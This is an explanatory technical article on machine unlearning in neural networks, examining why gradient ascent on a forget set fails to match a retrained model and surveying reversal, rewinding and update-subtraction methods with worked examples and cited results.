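# Why gradient ascent on a forget set fails to remove knowledge from large language models

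## What it means to make a model forget, and what gradient ascent does

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of some training data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Much of the early interest came from privacy law, especially the right to erasure in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Interest has since spread to copyright disputes and hazardous knowledge, such as how to make weapons. Retraining is rarely practical for large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, because a training run covers trillions of words and costs far too much to repeat for every request. Developers therefore look for ways to change the finished model directly. The simplest is gradient ascent, which applies the ordinary training rule with one sign flipped. A common argument holds that gradient ascent cannot make a model forget because training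 can't be run backwards.

### One training step, in both directions

A neural network is a large formula whose adjustable numbers, the weights, determine its output for a given input. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is on an example. A language model works on tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a passage is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens in the passage. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

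The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. In a training step the computer takes a batch of examples, works out the gradient and moves every weight a short way against its slope. The learning rate, η, sets how far. With θ for all the weights together and L(θ; B) for the loss on a batch B, the descent step is

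θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ; B)

where ∇L stands for the gradient. The ascent step, on a set F of examples to forget, is

θ ← θ + η ∇L(θ; F)

Gradient ascent differs from ordinary training only in the choice of examples and the sign of the update. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) defines it as computing the usual gradient and flipping its sign in the update. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) equivalently describes the step as descent on the negative of the loss.

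A model with a single weight illustrates how gradient ascent works. Suppose the model outputs the number w whatever the input, the loss is the squared error, and the training data are the numbers 1 and 3. Gradient descent settles at w = 2, which minimizes (w − 1)² + (w − 3)². If the model has to forget the 3, the right answer is w = 1, where training on the 1 alone would have settled. Gradient ascent on (w − 3)² with a learning rate of 0.1 moves w from 2 to 1.8, and then to 1.56, 1.27 and 0.93. It passes the right answer between the third and fourth steps and continues in larger and larger steps, until w is about −35 after twenty. The update doesn't depend on the retained 1, so nothing in it determines where to stop.

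### The terms

Suppose a publisher asks a developer to remove one detective novel from a model trained on a million books. The novel is the *forget set*, the training examples whose influence the developer wants to remove. The other 999,999 books are the *retain set*, whose influence should stay. The *retrained model* is the one that the same training would have produced from the retain set alone. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call it the oracle, and it is the usual standard for judging success.

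What counts as matching it needs some care, because training involves chance. Random starting weights and a shuffled order of examples give a different model on every run. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, therefore state the goal in terms of probability distributions. The distribution of models that come out of unlearning has to lie within a tolerance τ of the distribution that retraining would give, under some stated measure of distance. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, use a more concrete test, which they call *retrain equivalence*. Take m test inputs x₁ to xₘ, compare the predictions of the unlearned model with those of the retrained model, and require that

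(1/m) Σ ‖Pred(unlearned, xᵢ) − Pred(retrained, xᵢ)‖² ≤ ε

for some small ε. The test looks at predictions only, so two models with very different weights can pass it.

Unlearning methods differ in which data they touch. *Local unlearning* uses only gradients computed on the forget set: the developer opens the novel and no other book. Plain ascent is local. *Descent-ascent* adds ordinary training on retained data, for instance one step uphill on the novel and one step downhill on a batch of the other books. In a single update, with R for the retained data and a separate learning rate for each part, it reads

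θ ← θ − η₁ ∇L(θ; R) + η₂ ∇L(θ; F)

Training shows *path dependence* when the result depends on the order of the data as well as on the data themselves. A model trained on the novel and then on cookery books may end up with different weights from one trained on the cookery books first. A model is *overparameterised* when it has so many weights that many different settings of them fit the training data equally well, much as infinitely many parabolas pass through the same two points.

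### Where ascent came from, and why people use it

Gradient ascent entered the unlearning literature as a baseline. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) proposed making image classifiers forget by adding carefully shaped noise to their weights. It compared this with four simpler baselines, including one called Negative Gradient (often NegGrad in later papers). The paper's description of Negative Gradient is slightly inconsistent. In the text, the method fine-tunes on the whole training set and flips the sign of the gradient for the images to forget, which is close to descent-ascent. In the caption of the results table, it fine-tunes on the forget set alone. Its stated purpose was only to damage the features that the network uses to classify those images correctly.

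Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) applied gradient ascent unlearning to language models in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. They maximised the standard next-token loss on the passages to be forgotten, and reported that this protected the passages from extraction with about 3.5 million times less computation than retraining. In 2024, *Negative Preference Optimization* described ascent as a key component of many unlearning methods for language models and an important baseline on its own.

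Cost explains much of this. The computation in an ascent step depends on the size of the forget set, which may be a few paragraphs, and not on the retain set, which may be most of the public internet. Local methods also don't require the developer to keep or revisit the original training data. Yu and colleagues argue that, for current language models, revisiting even a small fraction of the retained data is prohibitively expensive and awkward to organise.

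Ascent is also intuitively appealing, because if descent on the novel put it into the model, ascent on the novel ought to take it out. *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2026), a paper on unlearning in specialised chips, describes ascent as "effectively reversing the original gradient descent updates". Reversing those updates is much more than Golatkar and colleagues required of ascent, and it is the idea that the argument against ascent is meant to refute.

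### Three things that "it fails" can mean

People who report that ascent fails may mean that the resulting model differs from the retrained model, that the knowledge is still in the weights, or that ascent has damaged the model for other uses. These are often confused, but the detective novel shows how one can be true without the others. Suppose the question is who committed the murder, and the retrained model, which was never trained on the book, answers "the butler" because butlers are a common choice in other novels.

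In one case, the unlearned model gives the wrong answer, "the gardener". No test can find any trace of the plot in its weights, and it does everything else as well as before, though it differs from the retrained model.

In another case, the unlearned model answers "the butler", as the retrained model does, and their other answers also match. But after the developer trains the unlearned model for a few steps on the opening chapter, which does not give away the ending, it can produce the ending again. The same training does not have this effect on the retrained model. The unlearned model therefore still contained the knowledge, even though its predictions matched the retrained model's and it had lost nothing useful.

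Less obviously, unlearning can succeed and still damage the model. Suppose the novel was also the model's main source on railway timetables of the 1920s. The unlearned model behaves exactly as the retrained one does and holds no trace of the book, but it has lost an ability that its users valued. Yoon and colleagues discuss a realistic version, in which a developer has to remove unauthorised worked solutions in mathematics. If retraining without them would make the model worse at mathematics, faithful unlearning must do the same. This damage is relative to the original model. If a method harms the model more than retraining would have, the model also differs from the retrained one, and in practice that is the more common problem.

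Measuring the first kind of failure requires a retrained model or a good stand-in for one. A low score on the forget set is not enough. Golatkar and colleagues tested their methods on forgetting 100 photographs of one celebrity while keeping the others. The retrained network misclassified only 15.3% of those photographs, because it had seen other pictures of the same person. A network that misclassified all 100 would have been far from the target, as was the Negative Gradient network, which misclassified none. The same applies to text. Yoon and colleagues point out that a retrained language model may still give a partly correct answer, so a model that refuses every question on the subject scores better at forgetting but resembles the retrained model less.

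For the second kind, *suppression* means that the model stops giving an answer although the information can still be found in it. *Removal* means that no test can find the information in the model unless the same test would also find it in the retrained model. The definition compares the model with a retrained one because one can always guess something about unseen data. In Golatkar and colleagues' example of a forget set of faces, anybody can infer that they probably have two eyes. Removal concerns only the extra information that someone could read out of the weights and could not have had from the retained data. Golatkar and colleagues formalise this with a "readout function", which is any procedure that takes the weights and returns a result. They count forgetting as complete when every such function gives results with the same distribution as it would for a model that never depended on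 the forget set.

Researchers can't try every procedure, so they try a few. One of the most useful is a *relearning test*, in which they train the model briefly on the forgotten material and see whether it learns that material faster than a model that never knew it. The same paper has a clean case, where the task was to forget one of ten celebrities entirely, with the following error rates.

| Error rate on | Retrained model | After Negative Gradient |
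|---|---|---|
| Test images | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| Images of the forgotten person | 100% | 100% |
| Retained training images | 0.0% | 0.0% |

By this measure ascent had done its job perfectly. Yet the network relearned the forgotten face very quickly, which Golatkar and colleagues took as a sign that very little information had left the weights. (Equal error rates do not prove that the two networks agreed image by image, so this is strong evidence of hidden knowledge and somewhat weaker evidence of a match.)

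Much smaller networks show both suppression and damage. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. Two of the features, A and B, had to share one axis, pointing in opposite directions. The researchers trained the output stage with a penalty on reporting B, not with gradient ascent. They scored the networks by how often the B output ranked an input containing B above one without it, where guessing scores 0.5. Training lowered the score from 0.853 to 0.504 and left the error on A unchanged. Restoring one number, the constant added to the B output, raised the score to 0.820, so the signal for B was still there. When they instead deleted B's direction from the four numbers, B did become undetectable at the output, but the error on A more than doubled, from 0.0203 to 0.0457.

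B survived the first experiment partly because the researchers had frozen the part of the network that held the signal. When they let that part train at the full rate, restoring the constant recovered nothing (0.501), though more flexible detectors still picked up some trace of B. The output can therefore be silent whether the signal is intact or nearly gone, and telling which requires looking inside the network.

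Golatkar and colleagues note an extreme case, in which adding enough random noise to the weights achieves total forgetting. This removes what the model learned from the forget set, along with everything else it could do.

Researchers disagree on whether to classify gradient ascent as removal or suppression. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) defines removal methods as those that target the influence of data on a model's parameters, and suppression methods as those that target its outputs. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models, names ascent as the typical method of those who intend removal, while Yoon and colleagues list it under suppression of outputs. Both classifications are reasonable, because ascent changes the weights but is guided only by the probability of certain outputs. The first is based on what the user intends and the second on what the update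 directly acts on, so neither establishes what is left in the weights afterwards.

### The argument that ascent cannot work

A recent statement of the argument comes from Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a July 2026 survey that treats unlearning as a security measure. The survey locates the weak point of ascent in one assumption, that local gradient updates can reverse the influence of the forget set. Set out in steps, the reasoning runs:

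1. The weights of a trained model are not a sum of separate contributions, one from each training example.
2. The weights at the end of training depend on the order in which the examples came.
3. Ascent on the forget set is not the inverse of the training that the model went through.
4. So ascent does not reach the retrained model.
5. So the knowledge remains in the weights.

Premise (1), in the survey's words, is that the weights are "not a linear superposition of contributions from individual data points". During the long training process, each update reshapes what earlier updates left, so the traces of different examples become entangled. If the finished weights were instead a starting point plus a separate share for the novel, for each cookery book, and so on, a developer could work out the novel's share and subtract it.

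Premise (2) is that this process is also path-dependent. If so, the list of training books alone would not determine the model's final weights, and a method given only the novel and those weights would lack part of the training history it needs.

For (3), inverting a training step would mean restoring the weights to their values before that step. Gradient ascent computes its gradients starting from the finished model's weights, whereas the original gradients were computed from the weights at each point in training. On this view, ascent follows a new path that raises the loss on the forget set, rather than retracing the old one.

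The remaining steps are conclusions about different kinds of failure. Step (4) is that the unlearned model differs from the retrained model, while step (5) is that the unlearned model still holds what it was supposed to lose. Shankar and colleagues move easily between the two because they grade forgetting on a three-level scale: "behavioral suppression", where the answers stop; "representation-level attenuation", where the internal traces grow weaker; and "true forgetting", where the model behaves like the retrained one and its internal representations hold nothing attributable to the forget set. A model that doesn't match the retrained one therefore cannot reach the top level, even if it retains nothing from the forget set. In their survey, they place plain gradient ascent and nearly all its variants at the lowest level.

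The five steps do not include damage to the model. The survey treats this damage as a separate weakness and attributes it to the weights involved in the forget set also supporting unrelated abilities.

The strength of the claim varies within the survey. The most careful wording is that there is "no guarantee" that local updates can reconstruct the retrained model's weights, and that ascent raises the loss "without necessarily removing" the underlying representations. The abstract makes the stronger claim that ascent leaves those representations "largely intact". The most direct theoretical evidence the survey cites is *Ascent Fails to Forget*, whose own explanation is the statistical dependence between the forget set and the retain set.

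## Whether a training run can be run backwards

Step (3) of the argument is that ascent on the forget set does not invert training. One step of gradient descent on a smooth loss can be inverted, contrary to the stronger claim, often made alongside step (3), that training is irreversible. Whether a whole run can be inverted depends on the learning rate, the precision of the arithmetic and what the developer recorded during training.

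### Undoing one step

Work on optimisation usually writes f for the loss and keeps L for a number that measures how sharply the loss can bend. L is the smallest number for which

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of weight settings x and y. Moving the weights some distance therefore changes the gradient by at most L times that distance. A loss is smooth, in this sense, if it has a finite L.

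Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues proved in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) that a gradient descent step is invertible if the learning rate η is below 1/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. Two different starting points cannot lead to the same place. If steps from x and y did, then x − y would equal η(∇f(x) − ∇f(y)), so the distance between x and y would be at most ηL times itself. Since ηL is less than 1, that distance must be zero, which means x and y are the same point.

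Every destination also has a starting point. Rearranging the descent step gives

θ_old = θ_new + η ∇f(θ_old)

The unknown θ_old appears on both sides, so the equation is implicit and a computer has to solve it. Lee and colleagues rewrite it as a proximal-point problem, which is to find the x that minimises ½‖x − θ_new‖² − η f(x). The first term keeps x near θ_new, and the second pushes it towards higher loss. When η is below 1/L, the first term curves upwards more strongly than the second can curve downwards, so there is a single minimum, and it is θ_old.

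An ascent step computes θ_new + η ∇f(θ_new) instead. The two formulas differ only in where they evaluate the gradient. Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, relate them to two standard ways of following a slope in steps. Ascent is a forward Euler step uphill, which uses the slope at the point where the step begins, while the exact inverse is a backward Euler step, which uses the slope at the point where the step ends.

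### A hundred steps down and a hundred back

For example, the loss f(θ) = θ²/2 has gradient θ, and its L is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, a descent step multiplies θ by 0.9 and an ascent step multiplies it by 1.1. Starting from 1, one descent step gives 0.9, and one ascent step from there gives only 0.99. The exact inverse solves θ = 0.9 + 0.1θ, which gives θ = 1.

After 100 descent steps, θ is about 0.0000266. A hundred ascent steps bring it back to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of its original value of 1. The exact inverse divides by 0.9 a hundred times and returns to 1, but this also multiplies any rounding error by about 37,600. If the computer had stored the final value to six decimal places, as 0.000027, the inverse would return to 1.02. With only four decimal places, the stored value would be 0, and the inverse would stay at 0.

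With small enough steps, ascent on the full training loss comes close to retracing descent, but the magnification of errors hardly changes. A thousand descent steps at a learning rate of 0.01 cover roughly the same distance as before, and a thousand ascent steps then recover about 90% of the original value. With 10,000 steps at 0.001, ascent recovers 99%. Errors are still magnified because descent moved different starting points closer together. The magnification is about 23,000 times at a learning rate of 0.01, and it never falls below about 22,000 times however small the steps.

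### When the learning rate is too large

In the same example, a learning rate of 1 sends every starting point to 0 in one step, so no procedure can recover the starting point from the result. *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks with Piecewise Analytic Activations* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) gives a less artificial example, in which the loss is 0.5θ⁴ − 3θ² + 8 between −2 and 2, and θ² elsewhere. At a learning rate of 0.5, one step sends every point outside that interval to 0, but at 0.25 this does not happen.

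They prove that the better-behaved case is typical. For almost every learning rate, a gradient step on a realistic network, including one with the attention layers that language models use, does not collapse a region of weight settings to a set of zero volume. This property, non-singularity, is weaker than having an inverse. In their example with a learning rate of 0.25, steps from 1 and 4 both end at 2, so the endpoint alone is not enough to recover the starting point.

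Real training often falls outside the conditions of the theorem by Lee and colleagues. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar note that a finite L almost never exists for neural networks. Even where the loss is smooth near the current weights, learning rates tend to be too large. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, recall an earlier finding that when training uses the whole dataset at every step, the largest curvature of the loss tends to rise until it hovers around 2/η. Curvature here means an eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Since L is at least as large as this curvature, the learning rate is then about twice what the theorem allows. In Cai and colleagues' own runs, on language models with up to 787 million parameters, training usually sat at a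 comparable limit, except when the learning rate had become small enough, for instance late in training, or when the batches were small.

A gradient step can still have a unique inverse when the step size exceeds 1/L. In a direction with curvature 2/η, the step reverses the sign of the displacement from the minimum and loses no information. But to reach 2/η, the curvature has to pass through 1/η, where the step reduces every displacement in that direction to zero. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) finds that the gradient step is in general not invertible for matrix factorisation models, one family of simple models.

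### What a full reversal needs

Even when each training step has an inverse, computing it takes more than the finished weights and the forget set, because the implicit equation uses the gradient on the original step's batch. If that batch held one page of the detective novel and thirty pages of cookery, undoing the step requires all thirty-one pages. Undoing the whole run requires every batch in reverse order. Gradient ascent on the novel alone would not retrace the run, even with infinitely small steps, because it uses a different loss from the one that training descended.

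Most training also uses an optimizer with a memory. Momentum, for example, moves the weights by a velocity v, a decaying average of past downhill directions. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, showed that this makes reversal easier if the developer has kept the velocity. Subtracting the last velocity, times the learning rate, from the weights gives the previous weights directly, with no equation to solve. The computer then works out the gradient g of that step's batch at the previous weights and recovers the previous velocity as

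v_old = (v_new + (1 − γ) g) / γ

where γ, the decay, is a number slightly below 1. In exact arithmetic, repeating this leads all the way back to the initial weights, at about the cost of the original training.

Maclaurin and colleagues report that the procedure "fails utterly" on a real computer. Each time training multiplies the velocity by γ, rounding discards its last digits. Reversal repeatedly divides by γ, which magnifies the resulting errors by a factor of 37,600 over a hundred steps at γ = 0.9, as in the example above. The reversed run ends far from where training began and usually overflows.

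They solved this by saving the lost digits. At γ = 0.98, this takes an average of only 0.029 bits per weight per step, about a thousandth of the storage needed to save every weight at every step. For a model with a billion weights trained for 100,000 steps, the total would be roughly 0.4 terabytes. The saved bits let them reverse the training of small networks exactly, which they did to tune settings such as the learning rate. Their explanation of why the bits are necessary is the best version of the irreversibility argument. Good optimisation sends many starting points to the same solution, so the starting point cannot be worked out from the solution alone. Setting γ to 1 would make the dynamics perfectly reversible, but training would no longer converge.

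Hardware adds unintended noise to training. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), a paper on proving who trained a model, reran the training of a small image classifier with the same initial weights and the same batches in the same order. The rerun ended 96% as far from the original as two independently trained models are from each other. Software settings that force deterministic arithmetic reduced this to 57%. Repeating single steps from saved weights gave an error of only 0.1%. These reruns went forward, but reversing a run also requires accounting for this noise.

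With enough control, a developer can remove the noise. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) recorded the order of the examples, the random seeds, the learning rates and the grouping of batches. He also fixed the hardware and software and saved the weights and the optimizer's state. He then replayed training forwards with the forget set's contribution set to zero. For a language model of 2.8 billion parameters, two separate executions of this edited run matched bit for bit. The run continued training a published model for 1,266 updates rather than pretraining one from scratch. The log took up about 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for one saved state.

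Replay was exact but saved little time. Removing a random 5% of the examples took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run, because the first of them came almost at the start. By X's calculation, removing even 20 examples scattered at random through one pass of training would require replaying 95% of it on average.

### Rewind-to-Delete

Reversal alone would not make a model forget in the required sense. It restores earlier weights, and going all the way back gives an untrained network. To approximate the retrained model, the developer has to go forwards again without the forget set. Mu and Klabjan's Rewind-to-Delete does this for part of the run:

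1. The developer trains for T steps of gradient descent on the full dataset and saves the weights from step T − K.
2. The developer adds random Gaussian noise to the final weights and uses the noisy model.
3. When a deletion request arrives, the developer returns to the saved weights.
4. From there, the developer takes K descent steps on the retain set alone.
5. The developer adds fresh noise of the same size and uses the result.

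If nobody saved the weights from step T − K, the developer can reconstruct them by starting from the final weights, before noise was added, and solving the proximal-point problem K times. This uses the loss on all the training data, including the forget set. As in the one-weight example, it magnifies errors wherever the loss curves upwards.

The saved weights still carry some influence from the forget set, because the first T − K steps used it. The noise is there to hide what remains. Mu and Klabjan bound the distance between the weights that the method reaches and those that full retraining would reach, and choose enough noise to blur a difference of that size. The result is a form of *certified unlearning*, a mathematical guarantee about what anyone could learn from the weights. For every set S of possible weight settings, it requires

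P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in S) + δ

and the same with the two models swapped. Here ε and δ are small numbers, and smaller means stricter. The probabilities come from the added noise.

S can be the set of all weight settings that fail some test, such as a relearning test, so the guarantee covers tests that nobody has invented yet. Suppose the retrained model has a 1% probability of failing a test. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the unlearned model has at most a 2.7% probability of failing it. With ε = 10, the bound is above 100%, so it doesn't limit the probability.

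The required standard deviation of the noise is

σ = 2mG · h(K) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (L n ε)

for a forget set of m examples out of n, where G is an upper limit on the size of any example's gradient. The factor h(K) falls to zero as K approaches T, when the method becomes a full retrain:

h(K) = ((1 + ηLn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1)(1 + ηL)^K

The noise falls slowly as more of the run is rewound. With ηL = 0.01, T = 100 and a very small forget set, rewinding half the run reduces the noise by only 38%, and rewinding 90% reduces it by 85%.

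The theorem assumes a smooth loss, bounded gradients and a constant learning rate no higher than 1/L. It also requires every training step to use the whole dataset, without momentum or Adam (the usual kind of optimizer for language models). In their experiments, Mu and Klabjan replaced the networks' activation functions with smoother ones and used large batches instead of the whole dataset. They also had to estimate L and G by sampling. Their printed formula for L divides the change in the weights by the change in the gradient, which is the inverse of the definition. If the experiments used the formula as printed, their noise levels do not correspond to the stated guarantee.

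In one experiment, researchers trained a network of 11 million parameters to classify photographs of 100 celebrities as male or female, and then removed every photograph of a few people, about 2% of the data. The scores below are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The last column gives the score of an attacker who tries to tell the forgotten photographs from ones the model never saw.

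| Model | Forget set | Retain set | Test set | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.984 | – |
| Retrained | 0.946 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.497 |
| Rewound 74%, no noise | 0.938 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.495 |
| Rewound 74%, with noise | 0.900 | 0.971 | 0.953 | 0.533 |
| Further training on the retain set, no rewinding | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.601 |

Without noise, the rewound model was close to the retrained one on every measure, though it had used 74% of the original number of steps. Less rewinding gave more erratic results. At 63%, the score on the forget set was 0.887, well below the retrained model's. The noise that the guarantee requires made the model worse on all the data and moved it further from the retrained one. Mu and Klabjan acknowledge that they got useful models only at very high values of ε, where the guarantee loses its literal meaning. The experiments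 therefore support rewinding as a procedure more than they support the certificate. They support it only with saved checkpoints, because they did not test the proximal-point reconstruction.

A second experiment, on predicting the length of hospital stays, provides little evidence. The original and retrained models both scored 0.745 on the forget set, so there was almost nothing to forget.

### Rewinding when batches are random

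In *Descend or Rewind?* (2026), Mu and Klabjan extended the guarantee to stochastic gradient descent, in which each step uses a small random batch. Two runs with different random batches would drift apart even on the same data. The proof therefore compares runs whose batches coincide as often as possible, and bounds their average distance. When the weights have to stay within a bounded region, the bounds for rewinding K of T steps are:

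| Type of loss | Bound on the average distance from retraining |
|---|---|
| General | 2Gm((1 + ηL)^T − (1 + ηL)^K) / (nL) |
| Convex | 2ηGm(T − K) / n |
| Strongly convex | 2ηGm(c^K − c^T) / (nμ), with c = √(1 − ημ) |

A convex loss is a single bowl, possibly with a flat bottom, and a strongly convex loss has a curvature of at least μ everywhere. The bounds for these two types also require a sufficiently small learning rate. On a strongly convex loss, all runs converge to the same point, so the influence of early steps fades and the number of steps to rewind levels off at a constant, however long the original training was. Neural network losses are of the general type, for which the bound grows exponentially with the length of the run.

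Randomness also increases the noise that the certificate requires. For the same bound on the distance, the noise is larger by a factor of 1/δ, which is 100,000 if δ is 0.00001.

The same paper compares rewinding with continuing to train the finished model on the retain set, which it calls descending. On the hospital data, rewinding moved the weights towards those of the retrained model, while descending moved them away from both the original and the retrained models and improved the score on the forget set. On the photographs, descending barely moved the model. Rewinding lowered the score on the forget set but left the weights about as far from the retrained model's as before. Mu and Klabjan suggest that the distance did not shrink because the theory guarantees a smaller distance only on average.

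### Why irreversibility does not settle the matter

A developer who has only a finished language model's weights and the forget set cannot run its training backwards. The other batches, their order, the optimizer's state and the digits lost to rounding are missing, and some steps may have no unique inverse because the learning rate was too high. Gradient descent is not irreversible in general, since Maclaurin and colleagues reversed it exactly. Developers who save checkpoints can load an earlier one instead of reversing the training.

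Step (3) is therefore correct, but step (4) does not follow from it. In the one-weight model trained on the numbers 1 and 3, ascent on the 3 does not reverse training, yet it passes through w = 1, the weight of a model retrained on the 1 alone. An exact reversal of a run that began at w = 0 would end at 0, which is not the retrained weight. Showing that ascent cannot reach the retrained model requires the argument's other premises, starting with the claim that nobody can separate one example's share of the weights from the rest.

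## Subtracting one example's contribution after training

Premise (1) of the argument is that trained weights are not a sum of separate contributions, one from each example. The weights are literally a sum of the initial weights and every training update, but the updates are not separate, because each depends on the earlier ones. Subtracting one example's update therefore leaves its effect on later updates in place. Two training steps are enough to work out the size of this error.

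### Two training steps

Suppose training starts at weights θ₀ and takes one step on example A, then one on example B. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two losses at θ₀, and H_A and H_B the Hessians of those losses at the same point. Multiplying a loss's Hessian by a small change in the weights gives approximately the resulting change in that loss's gradient.

The step on A moves the weights by −ηg_A. This changes B's gradient from g_B to about g_B − ηH_B g_A, so after the step on B the weights are at

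θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_B g_A

Training on B alone would have led to θ₀ − ηg_B. To get there, the developer tries an ascent step on A from the final weights. By then the weights have moved by about −η(g_A + g_B), so A's gradient has become roughly g_A − ηH_A(g_A + g_B). Adding η times this gradient gives

θ₀ − ηg_B + η²[H_B g_A − H_A(g_A + g_B)]

Ascent has removed A's direct contribution, −ηg_A. To second order in η, it misses the retrained weights by the term in η².

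The term H_B g_A is the effect of A on B's update. Training computed B's gradient after A's step had already moved the weights, and gradient ascent on A does not undo this effect. The term is zero if A's step does not change B's gradient, for instance because the two examples depend on separate weights.

The term H_A(g_A + g_B) is the change in A's gradient since training used it, so ascent adds back a different amount from what training subtracted. This term is zero if A's gradient is constant along the path of the two steps. The total error is zero if the two terms happen to be equal.

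The same calculation gives the effect of order. Training on B first and then on A leads to θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_A g_B, so the two orders differ by

η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

This order effect is zero if neither step changes the other example's gradient, or if both change it equally, as when A and B are copies. Ascent's error is the order effect minus η²H_A g_A. Even if order made no difference, ascent would still miss by η²H_A g_A, which is why one step down and one step up on the loss θ²/2 ended at 0.99 instead of 1.

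In the one-weight model, let A be the number 3 and B the number 1, with squared-error losses, a starting weight of 0 and a learning rate of 0.01. The step on A moves w to 0.06, and the step on B then moves it to 0.0788. In the opposite order, w ends at 0.0796. Training on B alone gives 0.02, while ascent on A from 0.0788 gives 0.0204, an error of about 0.0004. The order effect contributes −0.0008 to this error, partly cancelling the +0.0012 from the change in A's own gradient. A learning rate ten times smaller would make the error about a hundred times smaller.

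### Unrolling a longer run

Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, extended this calculation to t steps of stochastic gradient descent. They expanded every update around the initial weights:

θ_t ≈ θ₀ − η Σ g_i + Σ f_i

Here g_i is the gradient of batch i at θ₀, and f_i is the change that the earlier steps made to the update from batch i. With H_i for the Hessian of batch i at θ₀, it is

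f_i = −ηH_i (−η Σ_{j<i} g_j + Σ_{j<i} f_j)

The bracket is the distance the weights had already travelled before that step.

The sum of the g_i is a true superposition. Its terms do not depend on the order of the examples, and a developer can remove one example by adding its gradients back. If training makes m passes through the data in batches of b examples, the developer adds (ηm/b) g_x to the final weights, where g_x is the example's gradient at the initial weights. Thudi and colleagues call this single-gradient unlearning. It has the same form as an ascent step, except that ascent evaluates the gradient at the final weights.

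Single-gradient unlearning leaves the f_i terms in place. In the largest part of their sum, Thudi and colleagues count t − 1 products of a Hessian and a gradient that involve a given example. Each product takes at least as much computation as a gradient, so with one example per batch, removing them would take as much computation as training again.

These neglected terms can be large. Each has a factor of η², but there are about t of them, so together they are roughly ηtσ times as large as the example's direct contribution, where σ is a typical curvature. Taking more, smaller steps does not help, because ηt stays the same. At a learning rate of 0.01, a run of 10,000 steps has ηt = 100, so the approximation is reliable only if the curvature is well below 0.01.

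To measure success, Thudi and colleagues use the *verification error*, which is the distance between the weights of the unlearned model and those of the retrained one. This is stricter than retrain equivalence, since swapping two neurons in a network, along with all their connections, changes the weights but no predictions. Since computing the verification error requires the retrained model, they also derive a substitute that does not, the *unlearning error*:

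e = η² · (‖θ_t − θ₀‖ / t) · σ_avg · (t² − t)/2

where σ_avg is the average over training of the largest curvature. (The derivation appears to lose a factor of 1/η. This changes the scale of e but not comparisons between runs with the same learning rate.)

They tested the substitute on two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also tested it on DistilBERT, a small language model trained to tell positive from negative IMDb film reviews. In each case they removed one batch and compared the result with a model retrained without it. Over 160 image-classification set-ups, the correlation between the unlearning error and the verification error was 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on CIFAR-100. For the film reviews it was 0.998.

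The formula for e contains the distance that the weights travel, so one way to reduce e is to keep this distance short. Adding a term to the loss that penalises the spread of the model's outputs does this. On IMDb, the penalty reduced the verification error from 4.35 to 0.57, while accuracy barely changed (92.13% and 92.09%). The image classifiers lost more accuracy. The strongest penalty reduced the unlearning error of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 132 to 11.5, but accuracy fell from 77% to 35%.

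The correlations are good evidence about which models are easy to unlearn, but weaker evidence that adding the gradient back helps. If the weights hardly move during training, the original and retrained models end up close together, so the verification error would be small even without unlearning. The experiments also excluded momentum, Adam and changing learning rates, which the derivation does not cover.

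The formula the paper gives for its experiments also differs from the method it derives, because the formula evaluates the gradient at the final weights. If the experiments used the formula as printed, they tested a single ordinary ascent step, the same size as the original training step.

### Storing the updates

*Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) proposed saving the update from every batch during training, along with a list of the examples in that batch. To delete an example, the developer subtracts the updates from all the batches that contained it, and so does not have to decide at which parameter values to evaluate the gradient.

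In the two-step case, this turns the final weights into θ₀ − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A. The error from the change in A's own gradient is gone, but A's effect on B's update remains, so only undoing the most recent step is exact. Graves and colleagues acknowledge that if a model trains on three batches and the developer undoes the middle one, the result differs from a model trained on only the other two, because the last update would have been different.

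The researchers tested the method partly with *membership inference*, an attack that uses a model's outputs to infer whether the model was trained on a given example. On CIFAR-100, the attack identified 97.5% of the examples they wanted to remove before they subtracted the stored updates, and none afterward. Continuing to train the original model without those examples took three passes through the data to reach zero.

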